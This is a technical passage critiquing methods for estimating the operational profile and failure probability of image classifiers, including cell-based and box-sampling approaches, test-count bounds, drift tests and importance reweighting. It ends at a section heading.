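An early test for missing variety used the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. Likewise, if a generator can produce only S equally likely images, a batch of about $1.2\sqrt S$ will probably contain a repeat. In 2017, Arora and Zhang found near-duplicate faces in about half the batches of roughly 400 generated by one of the GANs they tested. By this formula, the model could produce only about 115,000 different faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in its training set.

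The test detects a severe lack of variety, but a generator can pass it and still leave out rare images. A model that can generate a trillion different daytime scenes but no night scenes would almost never produce a duplicate in a batch of 400.

Average likelihood is no better at revealing such gaps. Suppose night scenes make up 0.1% of an operational profile, and a model generates them a tenth as often as it should but is otherwise perfect. For colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, this error worsens the likelihood score by less than two ten-millionths of a bit per pixel value. If the classifier fails on half of all night scenes and on nothing else, its true failure probability is 0.05%, but an estimate based on the model would be 0.005%.

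The split-data test can also miss errors in the probability of rare images. If one kind of image occurs once in 100,000, a training set of 100,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none. Two separate sets both lack it 14% of the time, and the two networks may then both assign it far too low a probability.

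## Case studies that estimate an operational profile for image classifiers

Despite these difficulties, some engineers have estimated operational profiles for image classifiers, usually with kernel density estimates on compressed images instead of diffusion models. The later case studies build on the method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2021. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the probability $Op_i$ that an input falls in cell i and the classifier's error rate $\lambda_i$ within that cell, and add up the products:

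$$\lambda=\sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

This formula is exact, so any error in λ comes from the estimates of $Op_i$ and $\lambda_i$.

### Inputs with two numbers

Zhao and colleagues' toy problem comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1 with one of two labels, which could stand for a red and a green traffic light. The task is to train a classifier and then give an upper bound on the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input.

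The cells must be small enough for each to have a single correct label. The smallest distance between two data points with different labels is 0.004013, so Zhao and colleagues make the cells 0.004 wide. This divides the square into 62,500 cells (250 by 250). To get each cell's probability, they fit a kernel density estimate with a bandwidth of 0.2 and multiply the density at the cell's centre by the cell's area.

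To estimate the error rate, they draw random points from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong, which requires knowing the correct label. If the cell contains data points, they use the label of those points. If those points have different labels, they cautiously set the error rate to 1. If the cell contains no data points, they treat the label the classifier gives most often within the cell as correct.

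The estimated failure probability is 0.0049, and its 97.5% upper bound is less than 0.00001 higher. The classifier's error on the test set is 0.0180. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation on two artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
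| Dense | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |

The test error should be closer to the estimate of λ. The method assumes that the data come from the operational profile, which would make the test error itself an unbiased estimate of λ. But the test error is almost four times the estimate in the Siemens example and almost ten times the estimate on the sparse data. Zhao and colleagues take the low error rates within cells as a sign that the classifier is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the classifier's output.

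The vote in empty cells could also explain the gap. Suppose the classifier labels every point in an empty cell green, but the correct label is red. Green wins the vote and is treated as the correct label, so the cell's estimated error rate is 0, but its true error rate is 1. Zhao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. However, wherever the classifier's boundary between red and green is off by more than a couple of cells, some cells must violate this assumption. The gap is largest on the sparse data, where more cells are empty, which is consistent with this explanation. A small test set could also contribute.

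With more than two classes, the assumption isn't even sufficient. A classifier with ten classes can be right 20% of the time in a cell, which beats random guessing, and still give a wrong label more often than the right one.

### Independent errors

The narrow upper bound also depends on the assumption that the estimation errors in all the probabilities and error rates are independent. The true values may still be related, so a rare cell may also have a high error rate.

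The errors in the probabilities can't be independent. The bandwidth is 50 times the width of a cell, so the same data points determine the estimates for thousands of neighbouring cells. A patch as wide as the bandwidth contains 2,500 cells. If the errors within each patch rise and fall together, the true standard deviation could be up to about 50 times the calculated one. The upper bound would then be about 0.0053, still far below the test error.

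The errors in a cell's probability and in its error rate may also be related. If the data contain too few examples from some region, the density estimate there is too low. The region also has more empty cells, where the vote can hide mistakes. Both errors make the estimate of λ too low. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics tractable.

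### Compressing the images

A grid over pixel space would have far too many cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained variational autoencoders to reduce each MNIST digit to a code of 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 photograph to a code of 16. They then fitted the density and built the cells in this latent space, with cell widths of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10.

There are still far too many cells to assess. If we assume that the codes span six units along each latent axis, a range that covers nearly all of a standard normal distribution, MNIST needs $60^8$ cells, or about $10^{14}$, and CIFAR-10 needs $48^{16}$, or about $10^{27}$. Assessing one MNIST cell took 0.43 seconds, so assessing all the MNIST cells would take over two million years.

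Zhao and colleagues assessed only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the stated speeds, this takes about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. The estimated failure probabilities were 0.037 for MNIST and 0.234 for CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 0.024 and 0.085. They omitted the variances, so these estimates have no upper bounds.

They suggest adding cells until those assessed hold, say, 99% of the probability. One can then assume that the classifier is always wrong in the remaining cells, which gives a cautious estimate, or that its error rate there equals the average over the assessed cells. But they do not report how much of the probability their own cells hold, and it may be tiny. Training pushes the codes of a variational autoencoder towards a standard normal distribution. If the codes followed that distribution exactly, the 170,000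 most probable MNIST cells would hold about one millionth of the probability, and the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells far less. Real codes are more clustered, which raises the share. Still, even if the assessed cells held half of the probability, assuming that the classifier is always wrong elsewhere would put λ above 50%.

The error rates are also measured on generated images rather than real photographs. Zhao and colleagues draw codes from each latent cell and decode them into images. They then measure the error rate in a box around each decoded image, which is the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the decoded one by more than a fixed amount. Images decoded from 16 numbers are usually blurred. The estimate for CIFAR-10 is almost three times the test error, possibly because the classifier has trouble with blurred and noisy pictures, which it might never encounter in use.

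### The size of the code and the intrinsic dimension

Compression reduces the amount of data needed, because the density to be estimated is that of the short codes. For a density with two derivatives, halving the error takes 64 times as much data in 8 dimensions and 1,024 times as much in 16, compared with 12 million times as much at the upper end of Pope and colleagues' range for ImageNet. But the designer chose the code lengths of 8 and 16, and an autoencoder produces codes of the chosen length whatever the images are like, so the code length is not evidence of the images' intrinsic dimension.

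The choices do not follow the measured dimensions either. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used 8 numbers for CIFAR-10 instead of 16. It also used 8 for MNIST and 4 for the house-number images in SVHN, although Pope and colleagues measured a higher dimension for SVHN than for MNIST. It used 4 for the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, while Kamkari and colleagues estimated about 170 dimensions.

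A shorter code makes the density easier to estimate because it discards information. In the extreme case, an engineer could replace each photograph with its average brightness. A few thousand photographs would be enough to estimate the density of this number accurately, but the number would contain almost no information about what the photograph shows.

Discarding information is not in itself a mistake. If q(z) is the density of the codes and λ(z) is the share of errors among real images with code z, then

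$$\lambda=\int \lambda(z)\,q(z)\,dz$$

holds for any encoder, even one that keeps only the brightness. But λ(z) has to be measured on real images with code z, in the proportions in which they occur. The case studies use decoded images with random noise instead. This substitution is safe only if the code retains everything that affects whether the classifier fails.

Suppose an underwater robot must recognise its docking cage, and in one image out of 200 a fishing line hangs in front of the cage and causes an error. If the encoder does not encode the line, images with and without it get the same code, and the decoder produces a cage without the line. The true failure probability is at least 0.5%, but the estimate would miss these failures even with a perfect density over the codes.

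An autoencoder is likely to drop such a feature because it is trained to minimize the average error over all pixels and images. If the line covers 20 pixels of a 256 by 256 image, it makes up about 1.5 of every million pixels in the dataset.

*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) judges how well a test set covers the inputs expected in use by measuring how far the test images lie from the centre of their class. It measures this distance in a different latent space, the internal representation of the classifier under test. This space should retain the features the classifier relies on, but if the classifier fails because it ignores a feature, the space may lack that feature.

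### One correct label per cell

The method also requires every latent cell to have a single correct label. Zhao and colleagues base this on a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues, which found that differently labelled images in standard datasets are separated in pixel space. But the smallest distance in a dataset cannot grow as more images are added, so it is only an upper limit on the true gap. A smaller gap may require narrower cells, and halving their width multiplies their number by 4 in the two-dimensional Siemens example, by 256 in 8 dimensions and by 65,536 in 16.

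In the latent spaces, the smallest distances between differently labelled codes were 0.10 for MNIST and 0.19 for CIFAR-10. These gaps are not evidence that the classes are separate, because in high dimensions a sample of this size has gaps between all its points, whatever their labels. If 60,000 codes followed a standard normal distribution and were randomly assigned one of ten labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled codes would be about 0.12 in 8 dimensions and 0.48 in 16.

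The latent spaces also appear to mix the classes. Huang and colleagues grouped neighbouring codes and compared the groups with the class labels, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. The score was 0.57 for MNIST, 0.11 for CIFAR-10 and below 0.02 for SVHN. These groups are much larger than a cell, so individual cells could still contain only one class. However, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a similar code is weak evidence that two images belong to the same class.

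For some applications, such as the radiology datasets that Konz and Mazurowski studied, a gap between classes may not exist at any useful scale.

### Whether the data come from the profile

All the estimates assume that the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile. But CIFAR-10 is balanced, with 6,000 images in each of its ten classes, so a density fitted to it describes CIFAR-10 rather than the inputs of any deployed system.

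Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that this problem affects image datasets in general. Dataset makers usually choose a list of classes and then collect images for each, from search engines or with a camera. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling. It gives reliable estimates only under strict conditions, for example that the selection within each class is practically random and that the true share of each class is known from an outside source. Larger datasets do not help if the selection stays biased. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a study in which classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did much worse on new test sets collected in the same way as the originals.

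They conclude that tests on held-out images have little statistical foundation, but they allow an exception. All the X-rays a hospital takes in a year can serve as a random sample of its future X-rays if they change little from year to year. Zhao and colleagues propose something similar, fitting the profile to images recorded in earlier use. These images do not need labels, and a robot's camera can easily record millions of them. The assumption that future images will resemble earlier ones is reasonable for a system that replaces a similar one in the same place. It is weaker for a new kind of system, and also for a robot that chooses its own path, because its choices affect what its camera records.

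### Sampling boxes instead of ranking cells

Dong and colleagues revised the method to avoid ranking trillions of cells. They encode every image in the dataset, fit the density to the codes, and give each image a weight $w_i$ equal to its estimated density. They then pick k images at random, measure the error rate in a box around each, and calculate

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}.$$

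The weights double-count frequency if the images already come from the profile, as Dong and colleagues assume, because common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample. Suppose two regions of latent space have equal volume, 90% of images fall in the first and 10% in the second, and the classifier fails on every image in the second. The true λ is 10%. The second region supplies 10% of the sample, but each of its images has only a ninth of the weight of an image in the first, so the formula gives 1.2%. A plain average would be correct under this assumption. Dong and colleagues also report plain averages, but treat them as the special case of a uniform profile.

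Their variance formula accounts only for the choice of images. They assume that errors in the density and in the individual error rates are negligible by comparison.

The table shows the estimates from both versions of the method. Adversarial training means training a classifier on images altered to make it fail, so that such alterations cause fewer errors.

| Dataset and training | Test error | Most probable cells | Sampled boxes |
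|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.1% | not assessed | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | not assessed | 9.7% |

The two versions' figures for ordinary training on MNIST differ by a factor of 77, although the training and test errors suggest that both figures are for the same classifier or nearly the same one. Anyone making a safety case would need to know which figure was closer to the truth before relying on either. According to Goldman and Tsotsos, the strictest safety level for rarely used functions allows one failure in 10,000 uses, so an estimate that was wrong by this much would determine whether a system passes.

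On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but reduced the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. An engineer who relied on the estimate would therefore deploy the classifier that makes more mistakes on real photographs.

This can happen because the boxes contain mostly noisy images. Dong and colleagues assume that inputs are spread evenly within each box. For CIFAR-10, a box allows every pixel value to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 26 levels. A random image from the box has strong independent noise in every pixel. Pictures of the same scene from a slightly different angle or in slightly different light take up almost none of the box's volume. The estimate therefore mainly measures how well the classifier tolerates noise, which adversarial training improves.

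The size of the box is uncertain too. Both groups based the limit on the distance between differently labelled images, but Dong and colleagues used 0.3 of the brightness range for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, while Huang and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03.

### Underwater and ground vehicles

Dong and colleagues applied the revised method to a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment in a water tank. Its detector, a YOLOv3 network, must recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Each image has 196,608 pixel values, which the autoencoder reduces to 8 numbers. They say that the reconstructed images preserve the essential features of the objects and blur the less important background. They judged this from examples, and their judgement does not cover objects that are rare or absent in the training images.

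For simplicity, they also removed images with several labelled objects before choosing the box size. These images may well be among the hardest for the detector.

They repeated the study with a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. As they tested more images, the estimates for both robots converged and their variance shrank, but this would also happen if the profile or the boxes were wrong. Adversarial training improved the estimated reliability of the underwater robot but reduced that of the wheeled robot, whose average precision on test images fell from 0.99 to 0.80.

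Only one of Dong and colleagues' case studies has an independent check, and it does not involve images. It covers CORONET, a tool that uses a decision tree with 11 inputs to help hospitals predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. Their estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples. The estimated reliability fell as they enlarged the region around each patient's data, so the result depends on a size that the assessor has to choose.

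### The safety argument

Dong and colleagues show in detail how an estimate of λ would support a safety case for the underwater robot. They start with a hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through each flow of data in the system and ask what would happen if the data came too late, were wrong or were missing. For example, if the detector passes a wrong label to the path planner, the robot may come too close to the equipment it is inspecting. Such chains of events form the fault tree from which the engineers derive the largest acceptable λ.

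That limit depends on the tolerable risk of an accident, which is uncertain. Dong and colleagues suggest that the robot should be at least as safe as the human divers or remote operators who do the work now. They note that data on the safety record of these workers may be lacking, and urge companies to collect it.

The detector-level argument has four branches, which cover recognising an object when it first appears, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it afterwards. Only the recognition branch is developed. It uses one image per object, the one in which the object first comes into view, because successive video frames are too similar to treat as independent inputs. The operational profile therefore has to describe these first images, in which the object is often distant or partly hidden, rather than all the frames the camera records.

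The bottom claim in this branch is that λ is below the required limit with a stated confidence. Each of the method's assumptions appears beside it as a separate claim that needs its own justification. These assumptions include that the dataset represents the profile and that each cell has one label. This layout makes the weak points easy to find, but the benchmark studies do not provide the missing justifications.

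### Latent densities for finding faults

Huang and colleagues instead use the same kind of latent density to choose where to look for a classifier's mistakes. They score each test image by multiplying its estimated density by a measure of how easily small changes might mislead the classifier. They then search around the highest-scoring images for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the classifier gets wrong. The chosen CIFAR-10 images had about 12 times the estimated density of randomly chosen ones.

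This use needs less accuracy, because a poor density estimate wastes some testing effort but does not produce a false claim about λ. To check the density, Huang and colleagues drew 1,000 codes from it, decoded them into images, and found that these resembled the training data much more closely than images from evenly spread codes did. They measured resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares only the means and covariances of image features, so the check could miss errors in the probability of rare images.

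Favouring dense regions also directs the search away from rare situations. This is efficient if all failures are equally harmful, but a safety engineer may care most about rare failures with severe consequences.

Huang and colleagues also show the risk of creating test images directly from latent codes. The true labels of some of these images were hard to determine, and one made from a handwritten 7 looked like a 1. If the classifier labeled it a 1, the test would wrongly record an error.

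### Unsolved difficulties

Zhao and colleagues end with a list of open problems, which Dong and colleagues repeat with small changes. The problems include the accuracy of the profile, how to determine the correct labels of untested inputs, and how natural variation distributes inputs within a small region. They also include how to measure low error rates there and how to choose an unbiased sample of regions to test. They expect these problems to be easier for self-driving cars, because companies have recorded millions of miles of driving.

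Zhao, the lead researcher of the original method, revises part of its reasoning in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). Zhao separates how often a task occurs from how its concrete inputs vary, and asks for evidence about both. For a classifier, the task might be to recognise a certain road sign, and the inputs would vary with camera angle and weather. Zhao states that a small distance between two inputs, in pixels or in a latent space, does not establish that they represent the same task. The cells and boxes in the earlier studies rely on such distances.

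Zhao also warns against counting this variation twice. The two 2021 papers summarise their approach as "reliability equals generalisability times robustness". Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of randomly sampled operational images, which already contain the natural variation in angle, light and noise. If it is also right on 95% of slightly altered images, multiplying the two figures gives about 90%, which understates its reliability in use.

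Some recent work avoids estimating a density over individual inputs. *DeepSample* (2024) estimates a network's accuracy in operation by labelling a random sample of inputs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns systems built from language models, divides the inputs into a few categories of similar difficulty and estimates only how often each category occurs. It reports a range for each frequency to avoid false precision when the usage log is short. For example, if 3 of 1,000 logged inputs belong to a category, a typical setting gives a range from 0.3% to 0.5%.

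## Reliability claims that need less than the full density

An assessor who only wants to know how often a classifier will fail can draw images at random from the operational profile and count the errors. This does not require estimating how probable each image is, because random sampling already weights the images as the cell-based model does using an estimated density.

### Tests without a failure

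Assessors of safety-critical software usually require it to handle a set number of random inputs without failing once, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes. Software with failure probability λ passes n independent tests with probability $(1-\lambda)^n$. After n tests without a failure, the assessor can rule out every λ for which this probability is below 5%. The remaining values satisfy

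$$\lambda\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Lowering this limit to 1 in 10,000 takes $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.9999$ tests, which rounds up to 29,956. The confidence level is 95% because a classifier that fails on at least 1 image in 10,000 would pass all of them at most 5% of the time.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the intrinsic dimension, because each test only shows whether the classifier was right or wrong. The same 29,956 tests are enough for handwritten digits and for street scenes. Stricter targets require proportionally more tests. For a failure probability of one in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number at about three billion runs, even if none of them fails.

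A classifier that fails on 1 image in 100,000, ten times better than the required 1 in 10,000, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 29,956 tests. An assessor who decides in advance to allow one failure needs about 47,400 tests. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of tests needed to estimate λ with a chosen margin of error. If the true value is half the limit of 1 in 10,000 and the margin is the same size, the formula gives about 77,000 tests. That many tests would produce only about four failures, which is few for the normal approximation the formula uses.

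Prior evidence can reduce the number of tests needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure before testing that the failure probability is below about one in ten billion. By the paper's formula, about 7,500 tests without a failure would then support the limit of 1 in 10,000. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief, which must itself be supported by evidence.

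### When the bound holds

The tests must be independent. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 29,956 images in 17 minutes, but successive frames are almost the same. If each scene lasts 100 frames and the classifier gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, the video contains only 300 independent tests, which raises the limit on λ from 0.01% to 1%.

The labels must also be correct. If the labelling process misses half of all failures, a record with no failures bounds only λ/2, so the upper bound on λ doubles. Some labels are hard to obtain even with complete records. Salako and Muhammad discuss a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the monitor makes the car brake, engineers have to reconstruct from the recorded data whether the original plan would have caused a crash, and the answer depends on their model of how other drivers would have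 reacted.

The images must come from the profile that the classifier will meet in future, and the classifier must stay the same. Suppose it fails a test and the developers repair it. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the repair changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. Restarting discards evidence that the software was worse than expected.

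In conservative Bayesian inference, a single failure can make a reliability claim impossible to support. Suppose the monitor brakes once when it should not have, and the assessor's beliefs put a minimum only on the total failure probability. Those beliefs leave open the possibility that a sufficiently reliable monitor never brakes unnecessarily. The false alarm would then prove that this monitor is not reliable enough, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no further testing can restore it. Salako and Muhammad find that an assessor with less detailed records, who knows that a failure occurred but not which kind, can reach a more optimistic conclusion, regaining the required confidence with a finite number of tests.

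### Frequencies of named conditions

An assessor may also want to know how often the system will meet particular conditions, such as rain at night or a partly hidden docking cage. Suppose a list divides all images into K conditions, and condition k has frequency $p_k$. In n random images, its observed share typically differs from $p_k$ by about $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)/n}$. The total variation error is half the sum of these differences over all conditions. It is largest when all conditions are equally common, and its expected value is never more than

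$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}.$$

Keeping it below ε therefore takes about $K/(4\varepsilon^2)$ images. For 1,000 conditions and ε = 0.05, that is 100,000 images, whatever their intrinsic dimension.

The curse of dimensionality returns if the assessor describes each image by many yes-or-no factors and wants the frequency of every combination. With 26 factors, the same accuracy requires 6.7 billion images. Named conditions have the advantage of letting the assessor decide how many distinctions to make.

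These frequencies are a poor basis for a strict limit on λ. If the assessor uses them as the weights in the cell-based model, an error of ε in the frequencies can change the calculated λ by up to ε times the gap between the highest and lowest error rates. With ε = 0.05 and error rates between 0 and 1%, the change can reach 0.0005, five times the limit of 1 in 10,000. Direct tests can check that limit with fewer images. The frequencies are more useful for showing where tests are scarce and for correcting old results when conditions become more or less common.

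A list of conditions also contains no information about how images vary within each one. Suppose a quarter of the views from steeply above are in dim light, and the chair classifier fails on 80% of those and none of the others. Its error rate on views from steeply above is then 20%. If the dim share rises to three quarters, that error rate rises to 60%. For the floor robot, 1% of whose images show the chair from steeply above, λ rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, although the frequency of every named condition is unchanged.

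The list may also be incomplete. In 1953, Good published an estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 30 kinds of situation each appear exactly once in 100,000 images, the next image has about a 0.03% chance of showing a new kind.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, extend this idea to failures by calculating an upper limit on the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary limit for a fixed number of tests is no longer guaranteed to hold if the developer keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. Li and colleagues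 tried their method on simulated data and on records of AI coding agents, not on images. The method needs a consistent way to decide whether two failures are of the same kind.

### Detecting that the profile has changed

All these results no longer apply if the profile changes. A two-sample test compares a set of old images with a new set and raises an alarm if they differ more than chance would normally produce. The images need no labels, so a deployed system can run the test continuously. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change.

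Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured how well such tests work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the new set of images by adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one class or making adversarial changes. They reduced each image to a few numbers before comparing the two sets. The best method overall used an ordinary classifier's probability for each class and tested each class separately. The table shows the share of changes it detected at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

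| Change | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Affecting 10% of images | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| Affecting all images | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Testing each pixel value separately, without reducing the images' dimension, detected 36% of changes with 100 images and 72% with 10,000. Reducing the dimension helps, but it can hide a change when images are reduced to class probabilities, because two different sets of images can have the same distribution of class probabilities.

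The test can raise an alarm even when the classifier remains reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, whose sixes lean slightly differently, but it had no serious effect on accuracy. In another dataset, the old and new images showed the same objects from opposite sides. The test detected this easily, but accuracy did not suffer.

Theory shows how the required number of images depends on dimension. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, study a test based on maximum mean discrepancy whose kernel gets narrower as the sample grows, so that it can detect finer differences. If p and q are the old and new densities on a d-dimensional surface, they measure the change by $\Delta=\int(p-q)^2$. For densities with two derivatives, their test is reliable once n exceeds a constant times

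$$\Delta^{-(2+d/4)}.$$

The number of pixels has no effect on the test's power. Cheng and Xie confirmed this with pictures of a rotated digit 8, whose angles were distributed differently in the two samples. The power stayed about the same when they increased the size of the pictures from 100 to 1,600 pixels.

Halving the difference between the densities makes Δ four times smaller, so the guarantee requires 131,000 times as many images for intrinsic dimension d = 26 and 47 million times as many for d = 43. These factors are larger than the ones for estimating a density, but Cheng and Xie suspect that their analysis overstates the number of images needed. A better rate holds for data that fill a d-dimensional space, and they conjecture that it also holds for data on surfaces. If so, the factors would be about 360 and 6,900, and detecting a change would be much easier than estimating the density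 but would still take many images.

Other tests have similar guarantees. The guarantee for neural-network tests in *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) also depends on intrinsic dimension, sample size and smoothness. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) runs a nearest-neighbour test with the settings for each possible dimension and corrects for the number of tests, so the user does not need to know the intrinsic dimension d.

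Changes concentrated in one place can be much easier to detect than the worst case. Cheng and Xie took two samples of about 6,000 MNIST digits and replaced 2.5% of one sample with a group of similar-looking 1s. A test with a narrow kernel clearly detected the difference, though they report only one trial. If the assessor already knows which change to look for, dimension doesn't matter. For example, if the share of night scenes rises from its usual 1% to 2%, counting them in about 800 new images gives an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

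Even a sensitive test for change does little to protect a claim of 1 in 10,000. If a new kind of image makes up only 0.1% of the profile and the classifier fails on all of them, λ rises to at least ten times the limit. A sample of 10,000 images would contain about ten of the new kind, far fewer than in any of the changes that Rabanser and colleagues tried to detect. By contrast, 29,956 labelled tests on the new profile would produce about 30 failures. A general test for change may therefore need more images than measuring the failure probability again, although its images need no labels.

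### Reweighting old test results

When the profile has changed, an assessor may want to reuse old tests instead of labelling new images. Importance sampling does this by giving each old image x the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where p is the old density and q the new one. The weighted share of failures then estimates λ under the new profile. Images that have become more common count for more, and those that have become rarer count for less.

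Uneven weights waste data, because a few heavily weighted images dominate the result. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) shows that n old tests are about as informative as n/ρ new ones, where ρ is the average of $w^2$ under the old profile and n/ρ is called the effective sample size. If the images vary in d independent coordinates, ρ is the product of d factors, one for each coordinate.

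Suppose each coordinate follows a normal distribution and its mean shifts by half a standard deviation. The weight for one coordinate is $e^{x/2-1/8}$, with x measured in standard deviations from the old mean. The average of its square is $e^{1/4}$, or 1.28, so d shifted coordinates give

$$\rho=e^{d/4}.$$

A shift of this size is small in any one coordinate, but its effects multiply across coordinates. The last column of the table gives the highest possible failure probability under the new profile when the failure probability under the old one was 1 in 10,000. This worst case occurs when all the failures lie on the side the profile has moved towards.

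| Shifted coordinates | Shrinkage of effective sample | Effective size of 1 million tests | Highest new failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 780,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 470,000 | 0.2% |
| 26 | 665 | 1,500 | 12% |
| 43 | 47,000 | 21 | 33% |

With 26 shifted coordinates, the 29,956 tests without a failure are worth 45. With 43, they are worth less than one.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a less pessimistic rule, that the number of old samples needed is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one. In this example that is $e^{d/8}$, or 26 samples for d = 26 and 216 for d = 43. The two rules differ because ρ depends heavily on rare, enormous weights, while the divergence averages the logarithm of the weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the exponential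 of the divergence is never larger than ρ and can be smaller by any factor.

But 26 and 216 tests are only rough thresholds at which the estimate begins to work. The theorem also allows for the spread of the logarithms, and adding one standard deviation raises the thresholds to about 330 and 5,700. For a rare event, Chatterjee and Diaconis replace the new distribution with its restriction to that event. If failures have a probability of 1 in 10,000 and are otherwise distributed like the rest of the images, this multiplies the original thresholds by 10,000, giving about 260,000 tests for d = 26 and 2.2 million for d = 43. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines this condition.

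A shift in a few known factors is much easier to correct. If only the camera's height and the brightness change, and images with a given height and brightness are distributed as before, all other factors cancel from the ratio q/p, so the assessor needs only the old and new densities of height and brightness. If both shift by half a standard deviation, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1.65, whether the images have 10 dimensions or 1,000. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about comparing treated and untreated patients. If a short summary contains everything that distinguishes the two groups, the groups need to overlap only in that summary.

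Correcting for a change in even one factor can greatly reduce the effective sample size if the change is large. The chair appears from above in 1% of the floor robot's images and 90% of the ceiling camera's. An assessor who reuses the robot's tests for the camera must give each view from above a weight of 90 and each other view a weight of about 0.1. This shrinks the effective sample 81-fold, so the 29,956 tests are about as informative as 370 tests on the camera's own images, because only about 300 of them show the chair from above. The correction also assumes that the robot's views from above look like the camera's, which may well be false.

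Changes spread over many factors are hard to correct even if each is small. D'Amour and colleagues study what follows if the ratio of two densities stays within fixed limits. If neither density is ever more than nine times the other, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most about 1.8, however many coordinates there are. For 43 independent coordinates, the average divergence per coordinate can then be only about 0.04, a third of what a shift of half a standard deviation produces. A practical warning sign is a classifier that can tell old images from new ones with more than 90% accuracy on an equal mixture, because the ratio must then exceed nine somewhere.

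Pixel noise can make reweighting fail even when the scenes have not changed. If a new camera's noise is independent in every pixel value and 1% stronger than the old camera's, the divergence for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is about 15, and its exponential is over three million. The assessor would have to calculate the weights from the scene instead of the pixels, and argue separately that the extra noise doesn't affect the classifier.

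Reweighting cannot help with images that the old profile never produced. Suppose a robot was tested only by day but will take 10% of its images at night. No weighting of the daytime tests can measure how often it fails at night. The daytime weights may be nearly equal, in which case the effective sample size will not reveal the problem. Without further assumptions, the old tests leave the overall failure probability uncertain by ten percentage points, so the robot needs new tests at night.

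Even when nobody can calculate the weights, an assessor may have reason to think the new profile is no harder than the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses this belief to apply evidence from winter driving to summer. In its example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse, and wants to show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. Added to 200 summer scenarios, the winter scenarios raise the guaranteed confidence from 84% to 90%, but further winter driving adds little because the assessor is still unsure how the seasons compare.

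### Where intrinsic dimension matters

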